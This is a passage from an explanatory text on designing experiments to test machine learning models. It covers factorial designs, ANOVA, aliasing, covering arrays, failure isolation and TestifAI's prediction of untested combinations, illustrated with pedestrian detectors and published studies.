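Testing every pair of factors can reveal how two factors interact. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) did so for one robot model and found that success rates under two changes were consistently lower than the product of the separate rates. With six factors, this design requires 22 conditions: the baseline, six single changes and 15 pairs. It measures each pair only in otherwise good conditions, so it misses any interaction that requires a third factor.

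### Testing every combination

A *factorial experiment* varies several factors together according to a plan, so the evaluator can separate their effects and interactions. A *full factorial* tests every combination of levels, so the invented detector needs eight conditions.

In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the statistician Ronald Fisher argued for factorial experiments partly because they are efficient. Suppose the evaluator can test 800 pedestrians. Changing one factor at a time puts 200 in each of four conditions, so the estimate for occlusion compares 200 pedestrians with 200 others and doesn't use the remaining 400. A full factorial experiment puts 100 in each of eight conditions and compares all 400 occluded pedestrians with all 400 visible ones. The same 800 pedestrians also provide equally precise estimates for contrast and location. Changing one factor at a time would require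 about 1,600 pedestrians to match this precision.

The full factorial measures every interaction without extra tests. Fisher also argued that an effect measured under varied conditions is a better guide to new conditions than one measured in a single setting. By that argument, occlusion's main effect of 21 points is a better guide than the 6 points it adds in good conditions.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares the two plans in a worked example with four factors. After 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, the margins of error were still fairly wide, and the evaluators could not estimate any interactions. They then ran each of the 16 combinations six times, or 96 runs in total. If the one-at-a-time plan split its runs equally among its five conditions, it compared 20 runs with 20 for each factor, while the factorial plan compared 48 with 48.

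Two levels per factor are enough to detect an interaction, but not to show how a factor's effect changes across its range. In the occlusion study by Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, occlusion caused most detectors to miss few pedestrians until more than half of the body was hidden. A factorial experiment comparing 0% and 40% occlusion would have found that occlusion had little effect on those detectors, alone or in combination with other factors.

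The number of conditions grows quickly as factors and levels are added. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They crossed three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Fog lowered the confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, at every level of obstruction. The detector's predictions varied most in dense fog with the sun below the horizon.

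This is the kind of data needed to study how occlusion and lighting interact, but the published results are not enough to determine how they do. Vassilev and colleagues present the weather factors as heat maps of two factors at a time, and the same corner of such a map would be the worst even if the two effects simply added up. Their highest level of obstruction also appears to be a fire truck parked behind the sign, which camouflages the sign without covering it. The obstruction factor therefore mixes occlusion with contrast.

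### Analysis of variance

*Analysis of variance* (ANOVA), which the previous section used to divide variation into shares, can also test whether an effect is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the evaluator tests 100 different pedestrians in each of the eight conditions and scores a miss as 1 and a hit as 0.

1. Measure the total variation. Subtract the overall average (0.175) from every score, square the differences and add them up. The total is 115.5.
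2. Measure the variation due to each effect. Occluded pedestrians average 0.105 above the overall average and visible ones 0.105 below it, so occlusion accounts for 800 × 0.105² = 8.82.
3. Subtract all seven effects from the total. The remaining 95.84 reflects differences between pedestrians in the same condition.
4. Divide each figure by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent comparisons it contains. Each effect here has one. The remainder has 800 − 8 = 792, which gives 0.121.
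5. Divide the figure for each effect by the figure for the remainder. This ratio is the *F-statistic*.

| Effect | Variation | F |
|---|---|---|
| O | 8.82 | 72.9 |
| C | 6.48 | 53.5 |
| L | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| OC | 3.92 | 32.4 |
| OL | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| CL | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| OCL | 0.02 | 0.2 |

When a factor or interaction has no effect, its F averages about 1 and exceeds 3.9 only 5% of the time. The F values for occlusion, contrast and their interaction are therefore much larger than chance would usually produce, but the F value for edge location is not.

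F measures how clearly the data show an effect, not how large the effect is. With 400 pedestrians per condition, F for location would rise to 10.7, although location would still add only 4 points. *Omega squared* measures size instead:

ω² = (variation due to the effect − its degrees of freedom × remainder per degree of freedom) / (total variation + remainder per degree of freedom)

Occlusion accounts for an estimated 7.5% of all variation, contrast for 5.5% and their interaction for 3.3%, after subtracting what chance would contribute to each. These shares barely change with more pedestrians.

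ANOVA assumes that scores are independent and vary about equally within each condition. Hit-or-miss scores violate the equal-variance assumption because they vary much more at a miss rate of 48% than at 4%. Logistic regression handles this better, although it measures interactions on the odds scale. If a simulator puts the same 100 pedestrians in every condition, the scores are not independent. The analysis then has to compare each pedestrian with itself across conditions, which usually makes it more precise.

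In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested how image preparation affects GPT-5's performance. The model cannot process a whole microscope slide, so users cut out square patches. The researchers crossed four patch sizes, three magnifications, three numbers of patches and two ways of presenting them, for 72 combinations. Because they tested every combination on the same 100 slides, they used ω² only to compare the factors and did not test for significance.

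Most interactions were small. The most consistent was between patch size and magnification, which together determine how much tissue a patch shows, so a single factor, field of view, might replace both. In prostate cancer grading, larger patches hurt accuracy when the model judged each patch separately and then took a vote, but not when it saw all the patches together. This pattern comes from only 20 slides, and the researchers treated it as exploratory.

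In *3D-DefectBench*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked eight vision-language models to find nine kinds of defect in computer-generated 3D objects. They crossed the models with three camera arrangements, seven kinds of image and four prompts, and collected about 5.4 million judgements. Interactions were statistically significant for all nine defects, but with that many judgements almost any interaction would be. The strongest interaction was between the model and the kind of image. Together, the interactions improved the fit about three times as much as the choice of model did, but for the geometric defects they also had many more coefficients (113 versus seven).

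The practical differences were modest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human labels and 1 is perfect agreement, the best and worst models differed by 0.17 on the geometric defects. For every other factor, the best and worst levels differed by about 0.02 or less. Zhao and colleagues concluded that one inexpensive setup was close to the best for every model.

### Aliasing and resolution

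A *fractional factorial* tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that each factor's levels are balanced. Suppose the evaluator can run only four conditions and picks O, C, L and OCL. Each factor is present (+) in two conditions and absent (−) in the other two. The column O × C is the product of the signs for occlusion and contrast.

| Condition | O | C | L | O × C | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
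| O | + | − | − | − | 10 |
| C | − | + | − | − | 8 |
| L | − | − | + | + | 6 |
| OCL | + | + | + | + | 48 |

The evaluator estimates the effect of edge location by comparing the conditions that include it with those that do not:

apparent effect of L = (6 + 48) / 2 − (10 + 8) / 2 = 18 points

Its true main effect is 4 points. The other 14 come from the interaction between occlusion and contrast, which raises the miss rate by 7 points when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it by 7 when their signs differ. In these four conditions, they have the same sign exactly when the pedestrian is at the edge, so the columns for L and O × C are identical. This is *aliasing*, where the evaluator cannot tell two effects apart because the chosen conditions always vary them together. Testing more pedestrians in the same four conditions would make the estimate look more certain without correcting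 it.

The estimates for the other two factors are less distorted because the interactions mixed with them are weak. Occlusion appears to add 22 points instead of 21, and low contrast 20 instead of 18.

Running the other four conditions (none, OC, OL and CL) resolves the ambiguity. In that half, location appears to have an effect of 4 − 14 = −10 points, as if standing at the edge helped. Averaging the estimates from the two halves, 18 and −10, gives the true main effect of 4, and halving their difference gives the interaction's contribution of 14.

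*Resolution* describes how badly a fraction mixes effects. In the four chosen conditions, O × C × L is always +. Statisticians write this as I = OCL, where I stands for a column of plus signs. The resolution is the number of factors in the shortest product that never changes sign, which is three here.

| Resolution | Each main effect may be mixed with | Each pair interaction may be mixed with | Example |
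|---|---|---|---|
| III | pair interactions | main effects | 3 factors in 4 runs |
| IV | three-way interactions | other pair interactions | 4 factors in 8 runs |
| V | four-way interactions | three-way interactions | 5 factors in 16 runs |

An evaluator who wants to know which pairs of factors interact therefore needs at least resolution V. Adding factors without adding runs soon makes the results hard to interpret. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) gives an example with seven factors in 16 runs, where 128 effects share 16 measurements, so each measurement mixes eight effects.

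Even at resolution V, the evaluator has to assume that the larger interactions are negligible. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) gives the usual justification, the *effect hierarchy principle* that interactions among many factors tend to matter less. The detector at the end of the previous section is an exception, because it misses 48% of pedestrians when all three factors are present and 4% otherwise. An evaluator who tested it under none, OC, OL and CL would measure a 4% miss rate each time and conclude that none of the factors mattered.

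A fractional design reduces the number of conditions, but not necessarily the number of pedestrians needed. Testing 200 pedestrians in each of four conditions measures a main effect no more precisely than testing 100 in each of eight, provided the effects are the same for every pedestrian. In a simulator, creating a new combination often takes little more work than creating another image of an old one, so there is little reason to accept aliasing with three factors. A fractional design makes more sense when there are many factors or when each condition is expensive.

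Training a language model is expensive. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the design or training of a small language model, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations at resolution V. Sengupta trained each combination twice with different random starting values and measured the loss, or prediction error, on new text. The three most useful changes lowered the loss by 0.098, 0.051 and 0.037 on average. The largest interaction was 0.012, and six of the ten pair interactions exceeded the margin of error. The interactions were small but repeatable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of runs.

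Testing the five changes separately would have given a misleading result for one of them, a gate on the model's attention layers. Added alone to the basic model, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019, so an engineer testing one change at a time would have kept it. But on average over the 16 combinations, it raised the loss by 0.002, which is within the margin of error.

The same result also casts doubt on the fractional design's assumption that only single changes and pairs matter. Under that assumption, Sengupta's estimates predict that the gate alone raises the loss by about 0.001. Instead, the loss fell by 0.019, which is nearly four standard errors from the prediction by the study's own estimate of noise. At least one interaction among three or more changes is therefore probably not negligible. Sengupta warns that the design cannot rule out such interactions, and that repeating the same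 runs would not help.

Researchers can also overestimate interactions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studied language models that look up documents before answering. The researchers predicted in their plan that 28 interactions between pairs of factors would together explain at least 20% of the variance in how faithful the answers were to the documents. The interactions explained less than that, although one pair stood out. The researchers had completed only 167 of the 242 planned configurations.

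### Auditing a vision model

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) uses factorial experiments to decide which training images to generate. The evaluator varies the factors in generated images, runs the model and applies ANOVA to its loss on each image. The evaluator then looks for *coverage gaps*, where the model does much worse at factor levels that were rare or absent in training, and *shortcuts*, where the loss depends on a factor that should not matter for the task. New images fill the coverage gaps, and pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut factor train the model to ignore it.

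For the main test, Sarkar trained a small network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart in dSprites, a collection of simple generated pictures. The 30,000 training images had two deliberate flaws. Each shape appeared only in its own third of the picture (left, middle or right), and the images covered only five of the 40 orientations. The network classified every training image correctly but got 49.9% of balanced images right, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

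The last column of the table converts each F before correction into a share of the variation in loss:

share = F × (levels − 1) / (F × (levels − 1) + images − levels)

| Factor | Levels | F before correction | F after correction | Share before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8.3 | 8% |
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 27% |
| Scale | 6 | 5.8 | 26.3 | 0.6% |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3% |
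| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9% |

Sarkar's audit labelled orientation a coverage gap and horizontal position a shortcut, matching the planted flaws. Sarkar then added 3,000 images aimed at these two problems and retrained the network, with and without a penalty for responding differently to paired images. For comparison, two other versions used the same number of images drawn from the full, balanced range of factors.

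| Added images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| Targeted, with penalty | 75.1 |
| Targeted, without penalty | 79.0 |
| Random, balanced | 82.4 |
| Domain randomization (all factors varied widely) | 85.1 |

The targeted images raised accuracy by 29 points, but the balanced ones did better without any diagnosis. Sarkar marks the two balanced versions as "oracle" references because they sample the full range of factors. But anyone whose generator can vary every factor can produce balanced images as easily as targeted ones. Targeting might work better when there are too many factors to cover evenly, but the experiments do not test this.

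The F-statistics are also a poor guide to importance. Shape's F-statistic is nearly five times that of orientation, but shape explains less than a third as much of the variation, because orientation has many more levels. Scale has a higher F-statistic than the planted shortcut, and both scale and vertical position are statistically significant. Under the paper's rule, a significant factor is a shortcut if it is irrelevant to the task and has no coverage gap, yet the paper labels neither scale nor vertical position as one.

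Horizontal position probably has a low F because Sarkar runs a separate ANOVA for each factor, which tests only main effects. A network that uses position to recognise shapes should do well on a square where squares appeared in training and badly on a square elsewhere. The harm then depends on the match between shape and position, just as it depended on the match between clothing and background in the earlier invented example. Performance averaged over the shapes may be similar at every position. The audit therefore detected only a weak sign of a flaw that an interaction test should have shown clearly. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with strong interactions may need a larger analysis.

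The paper also claims that an audit can use very few images. It describes an eight-run plan for five factors as resolution IV, but the plan is resolution III. The fourth factor's sign is the product of the first two factors' signs, and the fifth's is the product of the first and third, so each is aliased with a two-factor interaction. An eight-run plan can achieve resolution IV for at most four factors.

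The mistake did not affect the results, because Sarkar ran the audits on balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images instead. But this means the experiments never tested the promised saving.

### Sensitivity that moved elsewhere

In Sarkar's second experiment, a network outlined objects in generated scenes. Only the objects' material varied across the 500 training scenes, while the background, camera angle, light direction, light intensity and level of occlusion stayed the same. Correcting the network with targeted images and the penalty raised the average IoU over the classes from 0.948 to 0.998. Targeted images alone raised it to 0.9995, and balanced images raised it to 1.000.

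The F-statistic fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for background complexity and from 5.9 to 2.6 for occlusion, but rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this *sensitivity transfer* and suggests that a network prevented from using some irrelevant cues may rely on others. The F-statistic for scale rose similarly in the first experiment.

This could be a danger for anyone who repairs one weakness at a time, but F alone is not enough to establish it. F measures an effect relative to the remaining variation, and the corrected network made very few errors. If the remaining variation shrinks proportionally more than the effect of camera angle, F rises even though camera angle does less harm than before. Reporting the loss at each camera angle before and after correction would show whether the harm increased. The paper also does not report an audit of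 the network trained without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty caused the change.

The label "shortcut" is also doubtful here. Sarkar applies it to background complexity, but every training scene had the same plain background, so the network could not have used it to tell objects apart. The problem is a coverage gap, since the training data included no complex backgrounds.

### Producing the images

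Factorial experiments need a way to set each factor without changing the others. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman et al., 2022) presents a tool that places 3D models of objects in realistic scenes and lets the user combine changes in pose, lighting, background, texture, occlusion and camera settings. In tests with this tool, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, was very accurate overall at recognising an orange at 2× zoom. It failed at the same zoom when the orange was in front of a well-lit mountain landscape, which would not have been visible from the average accuracy at each zoom level.

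The 3D models themselves can lower accuracy. ResNet-18 recognised the coffee mug in only 13% of easy views on a white background, compared with 42% of real photographs of mugs. Harder conditions can therefore reduce its accuracy on the mug by at most 13 percentage points.

*PUG* (2023) uses a video game engine to produce more realistic pictures. One of its datasets has 215,040 images, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. Rendering them took about an hour on 64 graphics processors. The animal models stay the same in every scene, so if a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background must be responsible.

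A dataset can cross some factors fully and still alias others. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) introduces *FactorAtlas*, a dataset that crosses eight shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, and shows each combination in 24 settings. Pose, viewpoint, lighting and background all change together from one setting to the next. An evaluator can therefore separate the effects of shape and hue, but would struggle to separate the effects of lighting and pose.

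Image-generating models can produce or edit far more varied pictures, but *PUG* points out that they often fail to follow part of a written request. They may also change more than the user asked. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an editing method that altered hair colour, gender and makeup in a single step because these attributes occurred together in the data. The paper proposes a method that changes one attribute at a time.

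*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) measured such side effects in chest X-rays. An image generator gradually added fluid around the lungs while a classifier scored 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart, from 0 to 1. The median change in those scores was 0.46, even though the X-rays should have differed only in the fluid. Findings that usually accompany fluid in real patients changed most. Adding limits on unwanted changes reduced the median to 0.20 and barely affected control over the fluid. But the same classifier guided the edits and scored them, so the true side effects may be larger.

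Pasting in objects can also leave traces. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that one model detected generated objects surprisingly easily and investigates whether the model was responding to the sharp edges of the edited area.

A generator that changes two factors at once creates aliasing that no choice of conditions can remove. In Sarkar's third experiment, the generator was supposed to vary the shape, colour, size, style and position of simple objects independently. In a faulty version, the "rough" style also enlarged objects by 30% and the "sketchy" style shrank them by 21%, so a medium-sized rough object was almost as large as a clean object of the largest size. The F-statistic for style rose from 2.4 with the correct generator to 7.1 with the faulty one, while F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6.

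Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect faulty generators. But F for shape also fell from 8.7 to 4.6, although the fault did not involve shape. That change is almost as large as the one for style, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much F varies by chance. The method also needs a correct generator for comparison, which an evaluator using an image-generating model would not have.

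Measuring the images directly is simpler. An evaluator can outline the objects and compare their average area across styles, which will show that rough objects are larger. If the generator cannot be fixed, the evaluator can use each object's measured size in the analysis instead of the requested size. This separates the effects of size and style only if objects of similar measured size appear in more than one style.

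## Testing combinations without testing them all

Factorial experiments can separate the effects of a few factors, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If each factor has six levels (none, plus five degrees of severity), three factors make 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations and four make 1,296. Testing a model on 10,000 images under each of the 216 combinations takes 2.16 million predictions. If the order of the changes also matters, as it might for blurring and shrinking a picture, Arif and colleagues count 916 tests for three factors.

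Evaluators can avoid most of this work by choosing a small set of tests that includes every pair of levels at least once. Or they can run only the simplest combinations and predict the results of the rest.

### Covering every pair

The *t-way coverage* of a set of tests is the share of all possible combinations of *t* factors' levels that it contains:

t-way coverage = combinations of *t* factors' levels in the tests / all possible combinations of *t* factors' levels

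A *covering array* is a small set of tests with 100% coverage for a chosen *t*. An array for pairs (*t* = 2) is easy to build by hand. With two levels each of occlusion, contrast and location, there are 12 pairs of levels, and the first four tests below contain each pair once. To add distance, we can make the first three tests near and the fourth far. This leaves "far" untested with an occluded pedestrian, high contrast and the image centre, so we add a fifth test that covers all three pairs.

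| Test | Occlusion | Contrast | Location | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | high | centre | near |
| 2 | occluded | low | centre | near |
| 3 | occluded | high | edge | near |
| 4 | visible | low | edge | far |
| 5 | occluded | high | centre | far |

These five tests cover all 24 pairs, whereas testing every combination of the four factors would take 16 tests. They cover only 20 of the 32 three-way combinations, or 62.5%.

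The saving grows with the number of factors. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests are enough to cover every pair. In one test, all ten factors are at their normal level. Across the other five tests, each factor is abnormal in a different set of three, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two factors are then abnormal together at least once, and each is abnormal at least once without the other.

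Extra levels require more tests. Two factors with six levels each have 36 pairs of levels, so the array needs at least 36 tests. Programs such as ACTS and PICT build larger arrays automatically. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that valid tests must also respect constraints, which would exclude a combination such as bright sun at midnight.

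Even in ordinary software, testing every pair of values can miss faults. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that 93% of the failures in a NASA application took at most two values to trigger, but they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more.

The combinations an array is guaranteed to cover depend on how the evaluator defines the factors. In M³-Test, Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of the picture change and the kind and strength of the text change as four separate factors, so 25 tests covered every pair of levels from different factors. Only one of those tests combines blur with keyboard errors, at a single strength of each. If each version of the picture were instead a level of one factor and each version of the text a level of another, covering every pair would require testing all 400 combinations.

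*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) warns that testing each combination once may be inadequate for learned models. In the five tests above, occlusion and low contrast appear together only in test 2. If the model missed 40% of such pedestrians, the evaluator would need to test six of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

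Testing 100 pedestrians in each row would solve that problem, but the results would still be a poor basis for ranking factors. Suppose distance has no effect on the invented detector. The five miss rates would be about 4, 40, 14, 10 and 10%. The near tests average 19% and the far tests 10%, so greater distance seems to lower the miss rate by 9 points, but only because the worst pair happened to fall in a near test. This is a form of aliasing, since five results cannot separate four main effects and six pair interactions.

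### Finding the failing combination

When a test fails, the evaluator still has to find out which of its levels are responsible. Suppose a detector always misses pedestrians who are both occluded and low in contrast and finds everyone else. It has just missed one who is occluded, low in contrast, at the image edge and far away. The simplest method is to change one level at a time back to normal:

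| Level restored | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| visible | found | occlusion is necessary |
| high contrast | found | low contrast is necessary |
| centre | missed | edge location is not necessary |
| near | missed | distance is not necessary |

Four tests identify the failing combination only if the original test contains just one. If the detector also missed everyone who was both far away and at the edge, restoring any single level would leave one of the two combinations in place, so all four tests would fail and no factor would look necessary for the failure. *Identifying Failure-Causing Schemas in the Presence of Multiple Faults* notes that most algorithms for this task focus on a single fault.

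*Delta debugging*, which Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe for software, restores many levels at once:

1. Divide the abnormal levels into two halves and test each half alone.
2. If one half still fails, discard the other and repeat.
3. If neither fails, divide the levels into smaller groups. Test each group alone, then test everything except that group.
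4. Stop when restoring any single remaining level makes the failure disappear.

In the example with two failing combinations, testing occlusion and low contrast together would produce a miss, and testing each alone would not, so the search would end after three tests. A second search on the other half would find the other combination. The method avoids more tests when there are many possible causes. In 39 test runs, Cleve and Zeller narrowed 95 user actions that crashed a web browser down to three. In the worst case, the algorithm needs *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* changes. Its result may also contain a smaller failing set, because it does not check every way of removing several remaining changes at once.

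Before running new tests, an evaluator can also compare failing tests with passing ones. Suppose test 2 in the covering array fails and the other four pass. Each of its four levels also appears in a passing test, so no single level caused the failure. Three of its six pairs also appear in passing tests. The other three combine low contrast with occlusion, with the image centre and with a short distance. The evaluator can test the last two pairs together with a visible, low-contrast pedestrian nearby at the centre. If that test passes, low contrast with occlusion is the only pair left. A larger combination could still be the cause, such as that pair plus the centre position, so the evaluator should test the pair again at the edge and far away.

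With hundreds of tests, software can compare failures with passes by fitting a *classification tree*, which repeatedly splits the tests by the factor that best separates the two. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Combinations in Combinatorial Testing using Test Augmentation and Classification* (Shakya, Xie and colleagues, 2012) tried this on two faulty versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 12 inputs. All 156 pairwise tests passed on both versions. Of 4,309 tests that covered every set of five inputs, only 14 failed on one version and 18 on the other, too few to build a tree. The researchers therefore changed one level at a time in each failing test, which produced hundreds more failures. The resulting trees led them to the combination that caused the failures in one version and to one of the two responsible combinations in the other.

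Shakya and colleagues assume that a test always gives the same result. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that software testers call a test *flaky* if running it twice on the same program can give different results. A detector usually gives the same answer for the same image, but it may find one occluded, low-contrast pedestrian and miss another. Rerunning a failed image therefore shows whether that failure is repeatable, but measuring how often the combination fails requires new images of that combination.

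This variation can easily lead to the wrong combination. Return to the detector that misses 40% of pedestrians with occlusion and low contrast and 48% of those who are also at the edge, and assume again that distance has no effect. After a miss with all four conditions present, an evaluator restores one level at a time, using a new pedestrian each time. To identify occlusion and low contrast, the detector has to find the first two pedestrians and miss the last two:

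0.90 × 0.86 × 0.40 × 0.48 ≈ 15%

Comparing failing and passing tests is no safer, because one lucky hit would clear the guilty pair.

In a simulator, the evaluator can keep the same pedestrian and change only the conditions. The search then finds the failing combination for that pedestrian, and repeating the search for many pedestrians shows which combinations recur. With recorded images, the evaluator has to compare miss rates and decide what rate counts as a failure. At a threshold of 20%, the smallest failing combination is occlusion with low contrast. At 45%, it also includes edge location, and at 5%, any one of the three factors is enough for a failure.

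### Predicting the tests that nobody ran

*TestifAI*, the tool by Arif and colleagues, takes the second approach. It runs every test that changes one or two factors and predicts the rest. With six levels per factor, the numbers are:

| Factors changed | Tests with three factors | Tests with four factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 150 |
| 3 | 125 | 500 |
| 4 | | 625 |

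TestifAI therefore runs 91 of the 216 possible tests for three factors, and 171 of the 1,296 for four. A covering array could include every pair of values from three factors in just 36 tests, but it would mix the effects of different pairs.

The simplest prediction assumes independence and multiplies the success rates, so rates of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes predict 50.4% under all three. Arif and colleagues propose a *chi-square test* to check this assumption against the two-factor results. For each combination, the evaluator calculates

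z = (observed rate − predicted rate) / √(predicted rate × (1 − predicted rate) / number of images)

and then adds up the squares of z. If the observed rate is 69% on 1,000 images and the predicted rate is 72%, z is −2.1 and contributes about 4.5. Under independence, the sum over 75 combinations averages 75 and exceeds 96 only 5% of the time. With 10,000 images, a gap of just one percentage point would give a z of 2.2, so a large test can reject independence over differences too small to matter.

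A more serious problem is that multiplying raw success rates counts baseline errors more than once, as it did for the invented detector. One of the models in the study, the object detector YOLOv11, is right 82.2% of the time on unaltered images. Suppose that three changes had no effect on it whatsoever. The rule would predict 0.822² = 67.6% under two of them and 0.822³ = 55.5% under all three, while the true rate stayed at 82.2%. On the study's 1,000 driving images, z for a pair would be about 10, and the test would firmly reject independence for changes that do nothing. With three changes, the correction is to divide by the unaltered rate twice:

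predicted rate for three changes = rate 1 × rate 2 × rate 3 / (unaltered rate)²

Arif and colleagues also suggest that if every pair among three changes is independent, all three are likely to be independent in realistic cases. This does not follow, even with perfect measurements. Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in good conditions, and each of three factors lowers every confidence score by one unit. Margins above the detection threshold vary:

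| Margin | Share of pedestrians | Missed when |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 unit | 10% | any factor is present |
| 1 to 2 units | 9% | any two are present |
| 2 to 3 units | 41% | all three are present |
| above 3 units | 40% | never |

The detector finds 90% of pedestrians under each of three factors alone and 81% under each pair, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. The same multiplication gives 72.9% for all three together, but the detector finds 40%. This difference could not be predicted from the single-factor and two-factor results.

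TestifAI allows for dependence by predicting with a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each training example records the severity of every change and whether the model under test got that image right. Arif and colleagues tested the method on five tasks and ran every combination to obtain the true rates.

| Task | Model | Unaltered accuracy | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
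| Small photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6% | darkening, video errors, blur, exposure |
| Matching questions | RoBERTa | 91.2% | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation |

The main results use the first three changes for each task. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7%. Skipping the 125 three-factor tests cut the number of predictions the tested model had to make by 58%. TestifAI also stops a test early once the success rate settles, which raised the reduction to 62–83% on four tasks and made no difference on the fifth. Arif and colleagues summarise the reduction as 60–80%.

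The forest's predictions were within 10 percentage points for more than 90% of the 216 individual tests, but 91 of those tests had been used to train it. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, up to 17% of the predictions for those tests could be off by more than 10 points. Averaging over a region of the test space lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but the error still reached 10.9 points in the region where all three changes had a severity of at least 3, which contains no training tests.

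A forest is least suited to predicting those tests. It averages the results of training examples, so it can never predict a success rate below the lowest one it was trained on. For the invented detector with varying margins, it would predict at least 81% under all three factors, twice the true rate. Multiplication at least predicts that a third change does further harm. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings by checking them against some real three-factor results, which a user hoping to skip those tests would not have.

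They found that training on the simplest tests first gave better predictions than training on the same number of random ones. Adding a modest number of three-factor tests improved the four-factor predictions, and they recommend adding such tests if larger interactions seem likely. It is sensible to start with the most severe combinations, provided the images are still recognisable. TestifAI can estimate image quality from the simpler tests in the same way, but some pictures with equal quality scores were recognisable and others were not, so a person has to check them.

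### What coverage has predicted for learned models

Records of real faults support the use of covering arrays in ordinary software. For learned models, researchers have had to ask whether higher coverage finds more errors, and the answer has depended on what they covered.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea inside a neural network. Its tool, DeepCT, treats each neuron as a factor with two levels, active and inactive. If four inputs activate four neurons in the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111, they cover 20 of the 24 possible pairs of levels. The other four pairs are missing because the first and third neurons always match, as do the second and fourth. DeepCT then calculates small changes to an image that would produce a missing pair.

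DeepCT was tested on two small networks that read handwritten digits, using 50 images for which 10,000 random alterations had failed to cause an error. It found an error for all 50 images in both networks, and by the last layer about 10% of its tests caused one. The comparison favours DeepCT because it excluded the images on which random testing had worked. DeepCT also used an optimisation program to calculate its alterations, so its success may be due to that program rather than to the coverage. Having the same program produce randomly chosen neuron patterns, instead of patterns chosen for coverage, would have tested this.

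*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that covering neurons also takes a lot of computation in large models. The survey describes a later method that builds a covering array over regions of a *latent space*, a compressed representation of images that a network learns. Such an array can produce varied images, but Arif and colleagues point out that the images may not differ in ways a person can interpret.

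Cody and colleagues set out to answer a criticism by Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between neuron coverage and the number of errors on natural images. Cody and colleagues instead measured coverage over four properties of the images: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region in a latent space. They trained a network on upright digits, tested it on rotated ones, and compared which pairs of levels occurred in each set. In the last two columns, an image counts as "covered" if all its pairs occurred among the upright digits.

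| Rotation | Accuracy (%) | Upright pairs missing from rotated set (%) | Rotated pairs missing from upright set (%) | Accuracy, covered images (%) | Accuracy, uncovered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

Cody and colleagues emphasise that the third column rises as accuracy falls, but so would anything that increases with rotation, and the correlation disappeared in initial experiments without the latent-space region. The fourth column, which measures how much of the test was new to the network, is 7% at both 15° and 75°, although accuracy fell from 95% to 20% between those angles.

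The last two columns are better evidence because they compare images with the same rotation. The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle. But the digit is one of the four properties, so the uncovered images may include more of the digits that are hard to read when rotated. Comparing covered and uncovered images of the same digit would settle this.

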